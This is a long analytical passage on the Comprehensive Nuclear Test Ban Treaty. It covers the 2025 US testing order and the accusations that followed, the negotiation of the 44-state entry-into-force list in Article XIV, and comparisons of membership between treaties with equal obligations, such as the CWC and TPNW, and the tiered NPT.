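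At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. That department does not test nuclear weapons, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he meant.

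Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In early 2026 the US government alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. The Arms Control Association calls the available data on a seismic event on the day of the alleged test inconclusive, including data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations. Nobody outside the US government has confirmed the accusations against either country.

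Russia answered by threatening to match any American test. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated the threat in November 2026, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. He said Russia wanted all states to keep strictly to their moratoriums but would have to respond if the United States or anyone else tested. He also said Washington had no proof against Russia or China and could not have any.

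No state has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since the order, and the last acknowledged one is still North Korea's in 2017. The United States has meanwhile looked for better evidence. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States is pressing China for visits to each other's nuclear sites.

Trump's "equal basis" formula reverses the CTBT's principle of equality, under which no state may test, whatever the others do. His formula would let each state do what it believes its rivals are doing. If the American accusations were true, China or Russia would have broken the rule as the five understand it, but that would not entitle the United States to break it as well. If the accusations were false, the United States would be the first of the five to resume testing.

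### Why small explosions are hard to detect

The treaty's monitoring network relies mainly on detecting seismic waves, the vibrations that an underground explosion sends through rock. Even in 2006, when the network was only 60 percent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's low-yield first test. But smaller explosions produce weaker signals, and the weakest are lost among those from the small earthquakes and mining blasts that occur every day. Even when stations record a signal, it may not show whether a small explosion was nuclear or chemical.

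A state can also muffle, or "decouple", a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that less of the energy reaches the rock as vibration. The United States has imitated such a test by blowing up conventional explosives in a tunnel, to learn to recognise the kind of test it suspects China of conducting, according to Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

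Both sides used this difficulty during the negotiations. In 1994, supporters of small tests argued that there was little point in banning what nobody could verify. From early 1995, their opponents argued that any exemption would let cheats pass off their preparations as legal, because preparing for a permitted test of a few kilograms would look much like preparing for a forbidden one. The opponents had the better case. A limit of 500 tons would also have been hard to police, because inspectors would have had to measure an explosion's size, whereas under zero yield they need only show that one occurred.

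The drawback of a zero-yield limit is that the smallest violations may go undetected, and this affects states unequally. One government may obey the rule fully while another secretly carries out tests with yields of a few tons, and outside observers will see no difference. An experienced nuclear power is also more tempted to cheat, because it has the earlier results it needs to interpret a tiny explosion. Few countries have the satellites and other intelligence to investigate for themselves. In the Lop Nur case, most governments can only decide whether to believe the American accusation or the Chinese denial.

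Inspectors on the ground could settle some of these disputes by looking for radioactive gas and disturbed rock near the site of the suspected test. The CTBT allows such inspections at short notice, but only once it is in force.

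## Choosing whose ratification a treaty must have

Under Article XIV, the CTBT takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to UNODA, 35 have ratified and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Most of the governments that negotiated the treaty would have preferred an easier condition, which they could have copied from several earlier treaties.

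### Earlier treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, needed ratification only by the three states that had written it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. They signed it on 5 August and it took effect on 10 October. China and France never joined. But Johnson recounts that Australia and New Zealand cited the treaty against French tests in the Pacific at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France stopped testing in the atmosphere the next year.

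The NPT could take effect only after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any forty other states had ratified it. It recognised China and France as nuclear-weapon states but could take effect without them, and both stayed out until 1992. Johnson thinks the treaty would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state that had nuclear technology in 1968.

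The CWC was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, so Fiji's ratification counted for as much as Russia's. The 65th state ratified it at the end of October 1996, which set the starting date at 29 April 1997 and gave the US Senate a deadline. The Clinton administration argued that if the convention began without the United States, Americans would have no part in its important posts and decisions. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, shortly before it took effect.

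The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, set strict conditions for entry into force but let each ratifying state waive them for itself. A government could therefore join when it was ready, or hold back until a rival had joined, without delaying its neighbours.

### What the test-ban negotiators proposed

Sweden's draft treaty of 1993 followed the NPT and required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states. Australia preferred to require only a number of ratifications, as in the CWC, so that no single country's politics could hold up everyone else. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60, and Japan suggested 30. The United States wanted the five included whatever the number.

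Russia, Britain and France, and later China, also wanted the treaty to enter into force only after India, Israel and Pakistan had ratified it. These were the three states outside the NPT that had nuclear weapons or could make them. Britain's ambassador, Sir Michael Weston, said that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that the most important countries joined. His concern was reasonable, because a test ban without these three states and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT would have prohibited very little that the NPT did not already prohibit.

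At first the nuclear powers avoided naming India, Israel and Pakistan, since listing them beside the five nuclear powers might seem to recognise them as nuclear-weapon states. They looked instead for a neutral test that would include all three. Russia proposed requiring 65 ratifications, including those of every state that had a nuclear reactor or research programme according to the IAEA. Britain and France proposed requiring ratification by every member of the Conference on Disarmament, which they expected to admit Israel soon. China's proposal combined the two tests.

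Other delegations looked for ways around a hold-out:

- The United States suggested that 95 percent of a list might be enough. Alternatively, the ratifying states could meet after two years and waive the remaining ratifications, provided the five had all ratified. Mexico called this proviso "multi-hostage taking", while China complained that it discriminated against the five.
- Australia raised Tlatelolco's individual waiver. Critics replied that each member of that treaty arranges its own inspections with the IAEA, whereas the test ban needed a worldwide monitoring network, which cannot start one country at a time.
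- Austria proposed in June 1995 that, two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified could agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. The United States doubted that such an arrangement would have the legal force to get inspectors into a country that refused them.

In March 1996 Britain made the purpose of the lists explicit. It suggested naming the eight states that had nuclear facilities but no treaty obligation not to make nuclear weapons. Few states liked this. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan an official status, and Egypt would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's arsenal. Israel and India objected to being singled out. But Pakistan, which wanted to ensure that a test ban would also bind India, had the formula added to the working draft.

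States had several reasons for insisting on India's ratification. China did not want India to gain the standing of a nuclear power or become a serious military competitor. British officials apparently reasoned that a strict condition would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would hate to be the only state left outside the treaty. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in June that the condition would make the treaty a highly contentious issue in Indian politics.

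Russia may mainly have wanted to be sure that China would be bound by the treaty. Johnson reports that a former American official recalled a memo in which Moscow offered to conclude the treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states alone if the Geneva negotiations failed. The account is second-hand, and few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew of the offer, but it suggests that Russia's demand was less firm than it sounded.

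### June 1996

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in their last year, issued his first complete draft on 28 May. It required ratification by the 37 states that were to host the treaty monitoring network's main seismic stations or its laboratories for analysing radioactive particles. The idea was that a state which had agreed to host part of the network had in a sense already committed itself. Ramaker later described the formula as a placeholder meant to provoke a better one, but Russia, China and Pakistan promptly endorsed it.

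The scientists who had designed the network warned against tying it to this dispute. India called the tactics of some nuclear powers "coercive", and on 26 June it demanded that negotiators delete every monitoring station on its territory from the draft. The network lost its Indian stations, and India had one less reason to stay involved with the treaty.

On 20 June, Ghose had told the Conference that India could accept no limits on its own capability without a commitment to disarmament. She said India would not sign the treaty in its present form, and would not accept any wording on entry into force that affected "our sovereign right to decide" whether to join. Whatever India's motives, her objection to the article was sound. If India was not going to sign, making the treaty depend on its ratification could only delay the ban for everyone else.

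On the same day Ramaker circulated a new proposal, which worked in stages:

1. The treaty would take effect once all 37 states had ratified it.
2. If they had not done so after five years but at least 75 states had, it would take effect anyway 180 days later.
3. Any state that had ratified could first ask for a conference, which could decide by a two-thirds majority to go ahead.
4. A ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own obligations until the original 37 had all joined.

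The last step would have let Egypt wait for Israel, and Pakistan for India, without holding up anyone else. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected the proposal outright. The proposal was complicated, kept the station list that India had already denounced, and came eight days before Ramaker meant to finish.

A meeting on the subject on the evening of 26 June went badly. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony and would not be bullied. Weston also told the Germans and Japanese, who wanted a more flexible rule, that their role was only to pay for the treaty. The Mexican diplomat in charge then asked each delegation whether it could accept the existing article. Most seem to have understood this as asking whether they had instructions to oppose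 it, and only India said it could not accept the article. After President Clinton spoke to the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon, the British government told Weston to be more flexible, but by then it was too late.

### How the 44 were chosen

Ramaker's text of 28 June dropped the station list. Annex 2 instead names the states that passed two tests:

- They were members of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, the day after it admitted 23 new members, and formally took part in that year's session.
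- They appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with nuclear power reactors (April 1996) or research reactors (December 1995).

This produced a list of 44 states, made up of the eight that the nuclear powers cared about and 36 others, including Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire. The requirement to have taken part excluded Yugoslavia, which was barred from its seat, and Iraq. The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to block the treaty. If any of the 44 had not ratified after three years, the states that had could hold a conference on how to speed up ratification, but the conference could not waive the requirement that all 44 ratify.

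India worried that such a conference's "measures" could include sanctions. Ramaker stated for the record his understanding that the article "did not impinge on the sovereign right of any state" to decide whether to join, and that the measures did not mean Security Council action. The committee's report added that Article XIV placed no legal obligation on a state outside the treaty, even one whose ratification the treaty required.

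The United States and Russia then opposed any further changes because they feared losing agreement on the whole text, but they made one for China. The 28 June text let the treaty's 51-member Executive Council order an on-site inspection by a simple majority of 26 votes. China wanted a two-thirds majority of 34 because it feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it, and its ambassador said that it would not sign otherwise. The compromise was "at least 30 affirmative votes". As a result, 22 members can block an inspection by not voting for it, whereas the earlier text would have required 26 to do so.

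On 8 August India made a last proposal, that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications. India had apparently dropped its demand that entry into force wait for a disarmament timetable. The other governments told India and other non-aligned countries that negotiations were closed. Indian newspapers concluded that China got its amendment because it was a recognised nuclear power. That was probably part of the reason, but China was also offering to sign in return, and India was not.

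India then used the Conference's consensus rule to block the treaty. Disarmament treaties negotiated there had normally been adopted there too, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. India and Iran also refused to let the Conference send the UN a report, even one without the treaty text. In the closing minutes of the debate, Belgium asked for the text to be issued as an official document, which gave Australia a document to submit to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against. Ghose told the Assembly that "India will never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later".

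### Coercion or a veto?

India called Article XIV unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, under which a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Ramaker's assurance is a good answer to the legal objection, because the article gives India no duties and India has stayed outside the treaty for thirty years without breaking it. India was partly right about precedent. The 1963 treaty and the NPT had also named states whose ratification was required, but those states had helped to write the texts and wanted them to take effect. Article XIV was the first to name a state that had already announced its refusal.

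The charge of coercion looks weak, although the assurance did not address the political pressure that the list was meant to create. As long as India does not ratify, other governments can blame it for the CTBT's failure to take effect. But the CWC also puts pressure on states outside it, by restricting their trade in chemicals, and India joined that treaty willingly. India has suffered little for staying out of the CTBT. Ten years after its 1998 tests, it obtained a nuclear trade agreement with the United States that did not mention the treaty.

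The stronger objection is that the list gives each of its 44 states a veto. Any one of them can keep the treaty from binding anyone for as long as it likes, without giving a reason. The negotiators must have understood this, because they took care to leave out Iraq. The General Assembly could outvote India on adopting the text, but the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it.

The list also gave a veto to states other than the eight it was meant to catch. Colombia did not ratify until 2008, and Indonesia did not ratify until February 2012. Even if the nine present hold-outs had all ratified on the first day, the treaty would not have taken effect until August 2012, because Indonesia's ratification was also required.

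The CTBT plainly fails the fifth of the seven questions, whether every state has the same power over entry into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). It is one of 144 ratifying states that are not on the list, and their ratifications have brought entry into force no closer. Unlike in the NPT, the inequality does not follow military power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, formerly Zaire, had the same veto as the United States until it ratified in 2004. The CWC passes because any state's ratification could count toward the 65 it required.

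### The rejected formulas today

The number of Annex 2 ratifications has fallen as well as risen. Russia ratified on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023 to "mirror" the American position, the Arms Control Association reports. The association also lists each country's ratification date, so readers can check whether and when the treaty would have entered into force under the rejected formulas.

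| Condition | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Met in March 1999 |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Met in July 2000 |
| Any 65 states | India, August 1996 | Met in September 2000 |
| 75 states after five years, if the full list has not ratified | Ramaker, 20 June 1996 | Met; in force from March 2002 unless a conference of ratifying states failed to agree |
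| Each ratifying state may waive the list | Australia | Available to all 179 |
| Conference on provisional application | Austria | Possible since October 1998 |
| 40 states, including the five | Sweden | Not met: China, Russia and the United States missing |
| Waiver conference, once the five have ratified | United States | Not met: the same three missing |
| 95 percent of a list | United States | Not met: 80 percent of the 44 have ratified |
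| 65 states, including all with reactors or nuclear research | Russia | Not met: at least nine missing |
| All members of the Conference on Disarmament | Britain and France | Not met: at least nine missing |
| The five plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, March 1996 | Not met: only Britain and France have ratified |
| The 37 hosts of monitoring facilities | Ramaker, 28 May 1996 | Not met: China, Russia and the United States among those missing |

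For conditions that required only a certain number of ratifications, the date given is that of the last ratification needed, and the treaty would have entered into force some months later. Governments might have ratified faster or slower under a different rule. Still, the conditions that named no particular states would have been met by 2001, while those that required the five to ratify have never been met.

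Johnson puts most of the blame on the demand to include India, Israel and Pakistan. But leaving them out would not have been enough. The Swedish and American formulas would also have failed, because neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999. Opponents argued that the treaty would hinder the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

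Requiring a set number of ratifications, from any states, may have changed the Senate's mind about the CWC, but it probably would not have won approval for the test ban. Under Japan's rule and the 180-day wait, the test ban would have been in force since mid-September 1999, and rejecting it would have left the United States without a vote in a working organisation. That might have won over a few senators, but the treaty fell well short of the two-thirds it needed, and its opponents objected to the ban itself.

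Weston's point also still applies. A treaty that took effect without China could not send inspectors to Lop Nur, however many other members it had. The only nuclear-armed states it would have bound are Britain, France and Russia.

For Russia, though, the difference would have been considerable. In 2023 it only had to revoke its ratification of a treaty that had never taken effect. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and name the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. It might have done that too, but it could hardly have cited the US Senate's 1999 vote against the treaty as such an event.

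A plain number of ratifications therefore looks like the better choice, so long as cautious states have some protection. In 1996, some delegations suggested a rule that would have provided it. A state could attach a condition to its ratification so that the treaty would not bind it until a particular rival had ratified. Pakistan could then have waited for India without making Peru wait. Nobody turned the suggestion into a formal proposal.

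### The odds of 44 ratifications

A long list is risky even if every state on it is well disposed. Suppose that each of the 44 states is 95 percent likely to ratify eventually and that each decides independently. The chance that they all ratify is 0.95 multiplied by itself 44 times:

0.95^44 ≈ 0.10

A treaty that each state is almost sure to ratify has about a 10 percent chance of taking effect, and on average about two states will not have ratified it. If each state is 99 percent likely to ratify, the chance rises to about 64 percent. For a 90 percent chance, each state would have to be about 99.8 percent likely to ratify.

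A requirement for a set number of ratifications, from any states, is far easier to meet than one that names the states. If each of the UN's 185 member states in 1996 had had only an even chance of ratifying, the chance of fewer than 65 ratifications would have been under one in 10,000.

States do not have equal chances of ratifying, however, and they do not decide independently. The chance that all 44 ratify cannot be higher than the chance that the least willing one does. India had announced its refusal before the text was final, so in 1996 even 10 percent was too high an estimate, at least for the near future.

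Governments also wait for each other to ratify. Johnson's *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* reports what officials and experts in several countries told her in 2012 and 2013. The Chinese said they would be ready to ratify once it was clear that the United States would. In India she heard that there was no point reopening the debate until the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan was waiting for India, Egypt seemed likely to wait for Israel, and some Israelis wanted Egypt and Iran to ratify in return.

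Such links can improve the odds. If China, India and Pakistan were certain to follow the United States, and the United States were 95 percent likely to ratify, the chance of getting all four would be 95 percent. If the four decided independently, each with a 95 percent chance of ratifying, it would be 81 percent. But if the others followed the United States and it refused, the treaty would lose all four ratifications. And if Israel and Egypt each wait for the other to go first, they may never ratify, even if both would be content with the treaty.

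The list also affects what states do. A government whose ratification is required can ask for something in exchange, and Johnson expected that Pakistan might want nuclear trade benefits like India's. A hold-out also attracts less blame when eight other states are holding out than it would alone. China has been able to call for early entry into force for years without ratifying.

### What works without entry into force

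Much of the treaty's verification system is operating even though the treaty is not in force. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, reports 307 certified monitoring facilities, which send their data to Vienna on a provisional basis. After North Korea's first test in 2006, signatories had a preliminary analysis within two hours. The Arms Control Association considers the system more effective than the negotiators expected.

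But the network depends on continued government funding, and *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

Signatories also have the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which a nuclear explosion would surely do. This duty binds China, Russia, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel, but not India, Pakistan or North Korea, which have not signed. It is weaker than the obligations that come with ratification, since a state can end it by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The first Trump administration said it would not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty, and it is debatable whether that released the United States from the duty.

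Since 1999, the ratifying states have met about every two years in the conference that Article XIV allows. The 2025 draft declaration regrets "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states that have not ratified. It proposes mostly seminars, outreach and appeals. The conference can do little more, because the negotiators deliberately gave it no power to change the condition for entry into force.

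Provisional application, which Austria proposed in 1995, would go further. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The CTBT neither provides for it nor forbids it. In her 2009 history, Johnson drafted an agreement that would provisionally apply all of the treaty except Article XIV. The agreement would cover all ratifying states unless they opted out, and other signatories could opt in. It would end when the treaty entered into force.

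The main advantage of provisional application is that the members could start on-site inspections among themselves without waiting for the hold-outs, and would have a firmer legal basis for responding to a violation. Johnson also thinks it would make testing more politically damaging for any state, including those outside the arrangement.

It would do little about the present accusations, though. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified, and nobody is accusing them of secret tests. China, Russia and the United States would have to opt in before inspectors could visit their test sites, and a government that was cheating would have strong reason to refuse. States that have not ratified might also feel less pressure to do so if the others had found a way to proceed without them.

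Johnson recommended provisional application only as a last resort, once all but one or two of the 44 states had ratified and every reasonable effort to persuade the others had failed. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of three of the five nuclear-weapon states, so the first condition has not been met.

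## Whether equal obligations bring wider acceptance

Supporters of equal-obligation treaties often claim that states accept equal rules more readily than tiered ones and are more likely to keep them. Harald Müller, a German arms-control specialist, argued in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that states are more willing to cooperate on security when they see the rules as fair, and that rules they see as unfair can impede or even destroy that cooperation. If he is right, equal treaties should attract more members than tiered ones and lose fewer.

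The main disarmament treaties are open to 197 states: the 193 UN members, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue. The last column of the table shows how many of the nine states with nuclear weapons are members of each treaty. Those nine are the five that the NPT recognises plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

| Treaty | Obligations | In force since | Members | Share of 197 | Nuclear-armed members |
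|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Equal | 1997 | 193 | 98% | 7 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Tiered | 1970 | 192 | 97% | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Equal | 1975 | 189 | 96% | 8 |
| Test-Ban Treaty | Equal | Not in force | 179 | 91% | 2 |
| Mine Ban Convention | Equal | 1999 | About 160 | 81% | 2 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Equal | 2021 | 75 | 38% | 0 |

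The first three membership figures come from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey, and describe the end of 2025. Its NPT figure includes the Cook Islands and Niue, which are bound through New Zealand's ratification, and leaves out North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The UN's usual figure of 191 includes North Korea but not the Cook Islands or Niue.

The tiered NPT has one member fewer than the CWC and more than any of the other treaties with equal obligations. The NPT and the CWC share 191 members. India and Pakistan belong to the CWC but not the NPT, Egypt belongs to the NPT but not the CWC, and Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belong to neither.

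Near-universal membership does not prove that the NPT's members think it fair. Most of them never planned to build nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by joining, and some were under pressure to join. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy on the treaty's extension in 1995, reports that those who wanted to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament lost decisively. States can consent to a treaty for many reasons, so its legitimacy is harder to measure than its membership.

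The NPT has also kept nearly all its members. Only North Korea has left, and no group of states has tried to. The treaty's review conferences have ended without consensus three times in a row, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. The treaty's unequal obligations may not be the reason, since the CWC's review conference of May 2023 also failed to agree on a final document, according to NTI. Pretorius and Sauer ask when states could legitimately abandon the NPT, separately or together, since it has not delivered disarmament. They call the end of the treaty a taboo subject among arms-control specialists.

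### Two bans without the major powers

Many of the dissatisfied states wrote another treaty instead. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 forbids every party to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join first and destroy its weapons afterwards, by a deadline, much as under the CWC, but none has done so. At the end of 2025 all 74 parties to the TPNW were still bound by the NPT as well, so they have gained a second way to press for disarmament without leaving the older treaty.

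The Ban Monitor counts 42 states that rely on nuclear weapons for their defence, including nine that own them and 33 "umbrella" states, such as Germany and Japan, that rely on an ally's. By the end of 2025, none of the 42 had signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Of the other 155 states, 74 had joined and 25 more had signed, 64 percent in total. The treaty's obligations are the same for all 197 states, but support for it depends heavily on whether a state thinks it needs nuclear weapons.

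The Ban Monitor argues, more hopefully, that each new member adds to the pressure for disarmament, and that in recent years the TPNW has gained members at about the pace the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age. But this comparison overstates the TPNW's progress, because the NPT had three of the five nuclear-weapon states as members from the day it took effect. If every state that now supports the TPNW at the UN joined it, the treaty would have about 140 members, none of them with nuclear weapons.

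The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. Erickson recounts in *Changing History?* that in 1996 a UN review conference working by consensus failed to agree on a total ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the UN, where opponents could not block them. The United States asked for exceptions to suit its security interests, and the organisers refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the convention, and by 2017 it had 162 members. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

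The mine ban's organisers had to choose between an exception for a great power and an equal treaty without that power, and they refused the exception. The CWC's negotiators avoided this choice because the United States gave up its reserve before the text was finished. The mine ban still has some value without the exception. Erickson finds that many of the powerful states outside it have generally complied with its terms.

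The convention has been worse than the NPT at keeping its members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and all five had left by February 2026. They all border Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. They thought it too dangerous to do without mines next to a hostile state that had never given them up, and did not complain that the convention treated its members unequally. Heritage made the same objection to the CWC in 1994. Equal obligations do not answer this objection, because they apply only to states that join.

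### India and Egypt

The choices of India and Egypt show more than the totals do, because each government decided whether to join several treaties of both kinds. The table also includes their main rivals, Pakistan and Israel, for comparison.

| Treaty | India | Pakistan | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (tiered) | Outside | Outside | Member | Outside |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member | Member | Outside | Signed only |
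| Biological Weapons Convention | Member | Member | Signed only | Outside |
| Test-Ban Treaty | Outside | Outside | Signed only | Signed only |
| Mine Ban Convention | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Outside, votes against it | Outside, votes against it | Outside, votes for it | Outside, votes against it |

India at first seems to support the claim that equal obligations bring wider acceptance. It refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, but it joined the CWC and destroyed its chemical weapons. Comparing two decisions by the same country avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries, such as form of government and history with the great powers.

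The CTBT does not fit the pattern, because India rejected it even though it gives every state the same central duty. India had been the first country to call for an end to nuclear tests. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian institute, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "Stand-Still Agreement" in April 1954, a month after an American test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The institute says India rejected the CTBT four decades later because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which kept the benefit of their earlier tests, had turned a disarmament measure into a non-proliferation one.

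Defenders of equal treaties could therefore say that India refused the CTBT because it was equal only in wording, but this doesn't explain why India also votes against the TPNW, which would make all five recognised nuclear powers disarm completely. India says it wants a verifiable nuclear ban negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, with the other nuclear powers taking part. This is reasonable, since India would gain little by disarming alone. Still, a simpler explanation fits all its choices: India gives up weapons it can do without, and objects to inequality most when a treaty threatens a weapon it wants to keep.

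Staying out of the NPT also came to have fewer disadvantages for India. The European Leadership Network points out that India's nuclear trade agreement with the United States gave it terms almost equal to those of the five nuclear-weapon states, with no obligation to disarm. India got a better deal than the NPT's non-nuclear members, even though it had refused to sign the treaty.

Egypt ratified the NPT, which sets different obligations for different states, in 1981, but it refuses to join the CWC, which sets the same obligations for all. It has long said it will not join the CWC while Israel stays outside the NPT. Egypt may have a second motive for keeping a chemical option, since its forces are widely believed to have used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. But its stated reason fits its other choices. It has signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the CTBT without ratifying either, and Israel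 has ratified neither. Egypt also supports the TPNW at the UN and sent observers to a meeting of the treaty's members in March 2025.

Egypt evidently cares about equality, but it compares itself with Israel more than with the United States, and it considers all the weapons each side has. A chemical treaty that binds both countries equally would leave Israel with its nuclear weapons and Egypt with neither chemical nor nuclear weapons. Pakistan has made a similar comparison with India. It joined the CWC, as India did, and is waiting for India to join the CTBT.

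### Other explanations for the CWC's success

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined the ban on biological weapons and seven the ban on chemical weapons, but only two have ratified the test ban and none has joined the TPNW. All four treaties have equal obligations. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by 1990, at least for states with better weapons, and this explains the pattern more simply than equality does. Judging a weapon's value only by whether states agree to ban it would be circular, but there is separate evidence for chemical weapons. President George H. W. Bush renounced their use in 1991, even in retaliation, before there was a treaty to sign.

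The end of the Cold War also helped. Erickson argues that the uncertainty of the early 1990s gave smaller states and campaigners room to pursue agreements that the superpowers would previously have blocked. The CWC gained 65 ratifications in under four years and the CTBT in about four, while the TPNW has only 75 after nine years. The tiered NPT also gained support in the 1990s, as China and France joined in 1992 and its members made it permanent in 1995. Similarly, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, one tiered and the other equal, opened for signature only four years apart and, by the Ban Monitor's account, gained members at a similar pace.

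The CWC's ban on selling Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to non-members gave states a further reason to join. NTI reports that the ban took full effect on 29 April 2000. A country with India's chemical industry had an interest in avoiding it. But the Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members and no comparable penalty, so penalties are not necessary for wide membership. Trade penalties also help the NPT, whose members may sell nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards.

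Six treaties are too few to separate these causes. They do show that a treaty with tiers can become nearly universal, as the NPT did, and that equal obligations are not enough to bring in nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined the TPNW. There is no tiered chemical treaty to compare with the CWC, so the comparison does not show how much equality helped it. Equality probably mattered most to governments that were willing to give up chemical weapons but not to accept a lower rank than other states. India and Pakistan are the most likely examples, and Pakistan's ambassador had warned against a two-class treaty in 1989.

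### Inequality outside the treaty

Unequal rules can also come from outside a treaty. In *Unequal Power and the Institutional Design of Global Governance* (2014), Caroline Fehl, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, traced arms-control institutions from 1945 onwards to find out whether they had become more unequal. She distinguished three forms of inequality. In a hierarchy, members of the same institution have different rights, as in the NPT. An exclusive club admits only some states, though its decisions affect the rest. Informal arrangements have no binding text, which often gives powerful states more freedom to interpret the rules.

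HSFK's project page, *Institutionalized Inequality in Global Governance*, adds that inequality can lie in the rules themselves or in how states make them. Either can occur without the other. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but the Council that wrote it has fifteen members, five of them with a veto. The Mine Ban Convention also has equal rules, and Fehl notes that its supporters got them by keeping likely opponents out of the process. In this respect, the negotiations were less egalitarian than the failed UN talks that came before.

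Fehl traces the history of institutions through successive changes and explains each change partly by what earlier choices had made possible or ruled out. The study finds "institutional mutation", in which new forms of inequality repeatedly replace or supplement old ones as states adapt to shifts in power and in ideas of what is acceptable. It finds no recent trend towards deeper inequality.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with materials it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group because they did not trust the NPT alone to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1978 the group published conditions for buyers that went beyond the treaty's. The NPT's non-nuclear members, which already had lower status under the treaty, now also had to meet conditions set by a group that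 most of them did not belong to. The Australia Group did something similar for chemicals, and it continued after the CWC had given all members equal rights.

If Fehl is right, removing the tiers from a treaty may partly move the inequality elsewhere. Powerful states might accept an equal text more easily because they expect to keep some advantages outside it. The CWC's wide membership would then be weaker evidence that equal obligations attract states, although the Australia Group's controls are a much smaller privilege than a chemical arsenal would have been. Fehl also observes that clubs need more power than hierarchies do to enforce their rules, and that this power can come from controlling a technology. A club's influence should therefore decline as more countries learn to make what its members sell.

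The study explains how unequal institutions rise and decline but, by design, does not cover why individual governments accept or resent them. HSFK's page offers only a hypothesis that acceptance depends on costs and benefits, on how institutions respond to demands for justice, and on earlier institutional choices.

### Surveys and interviews

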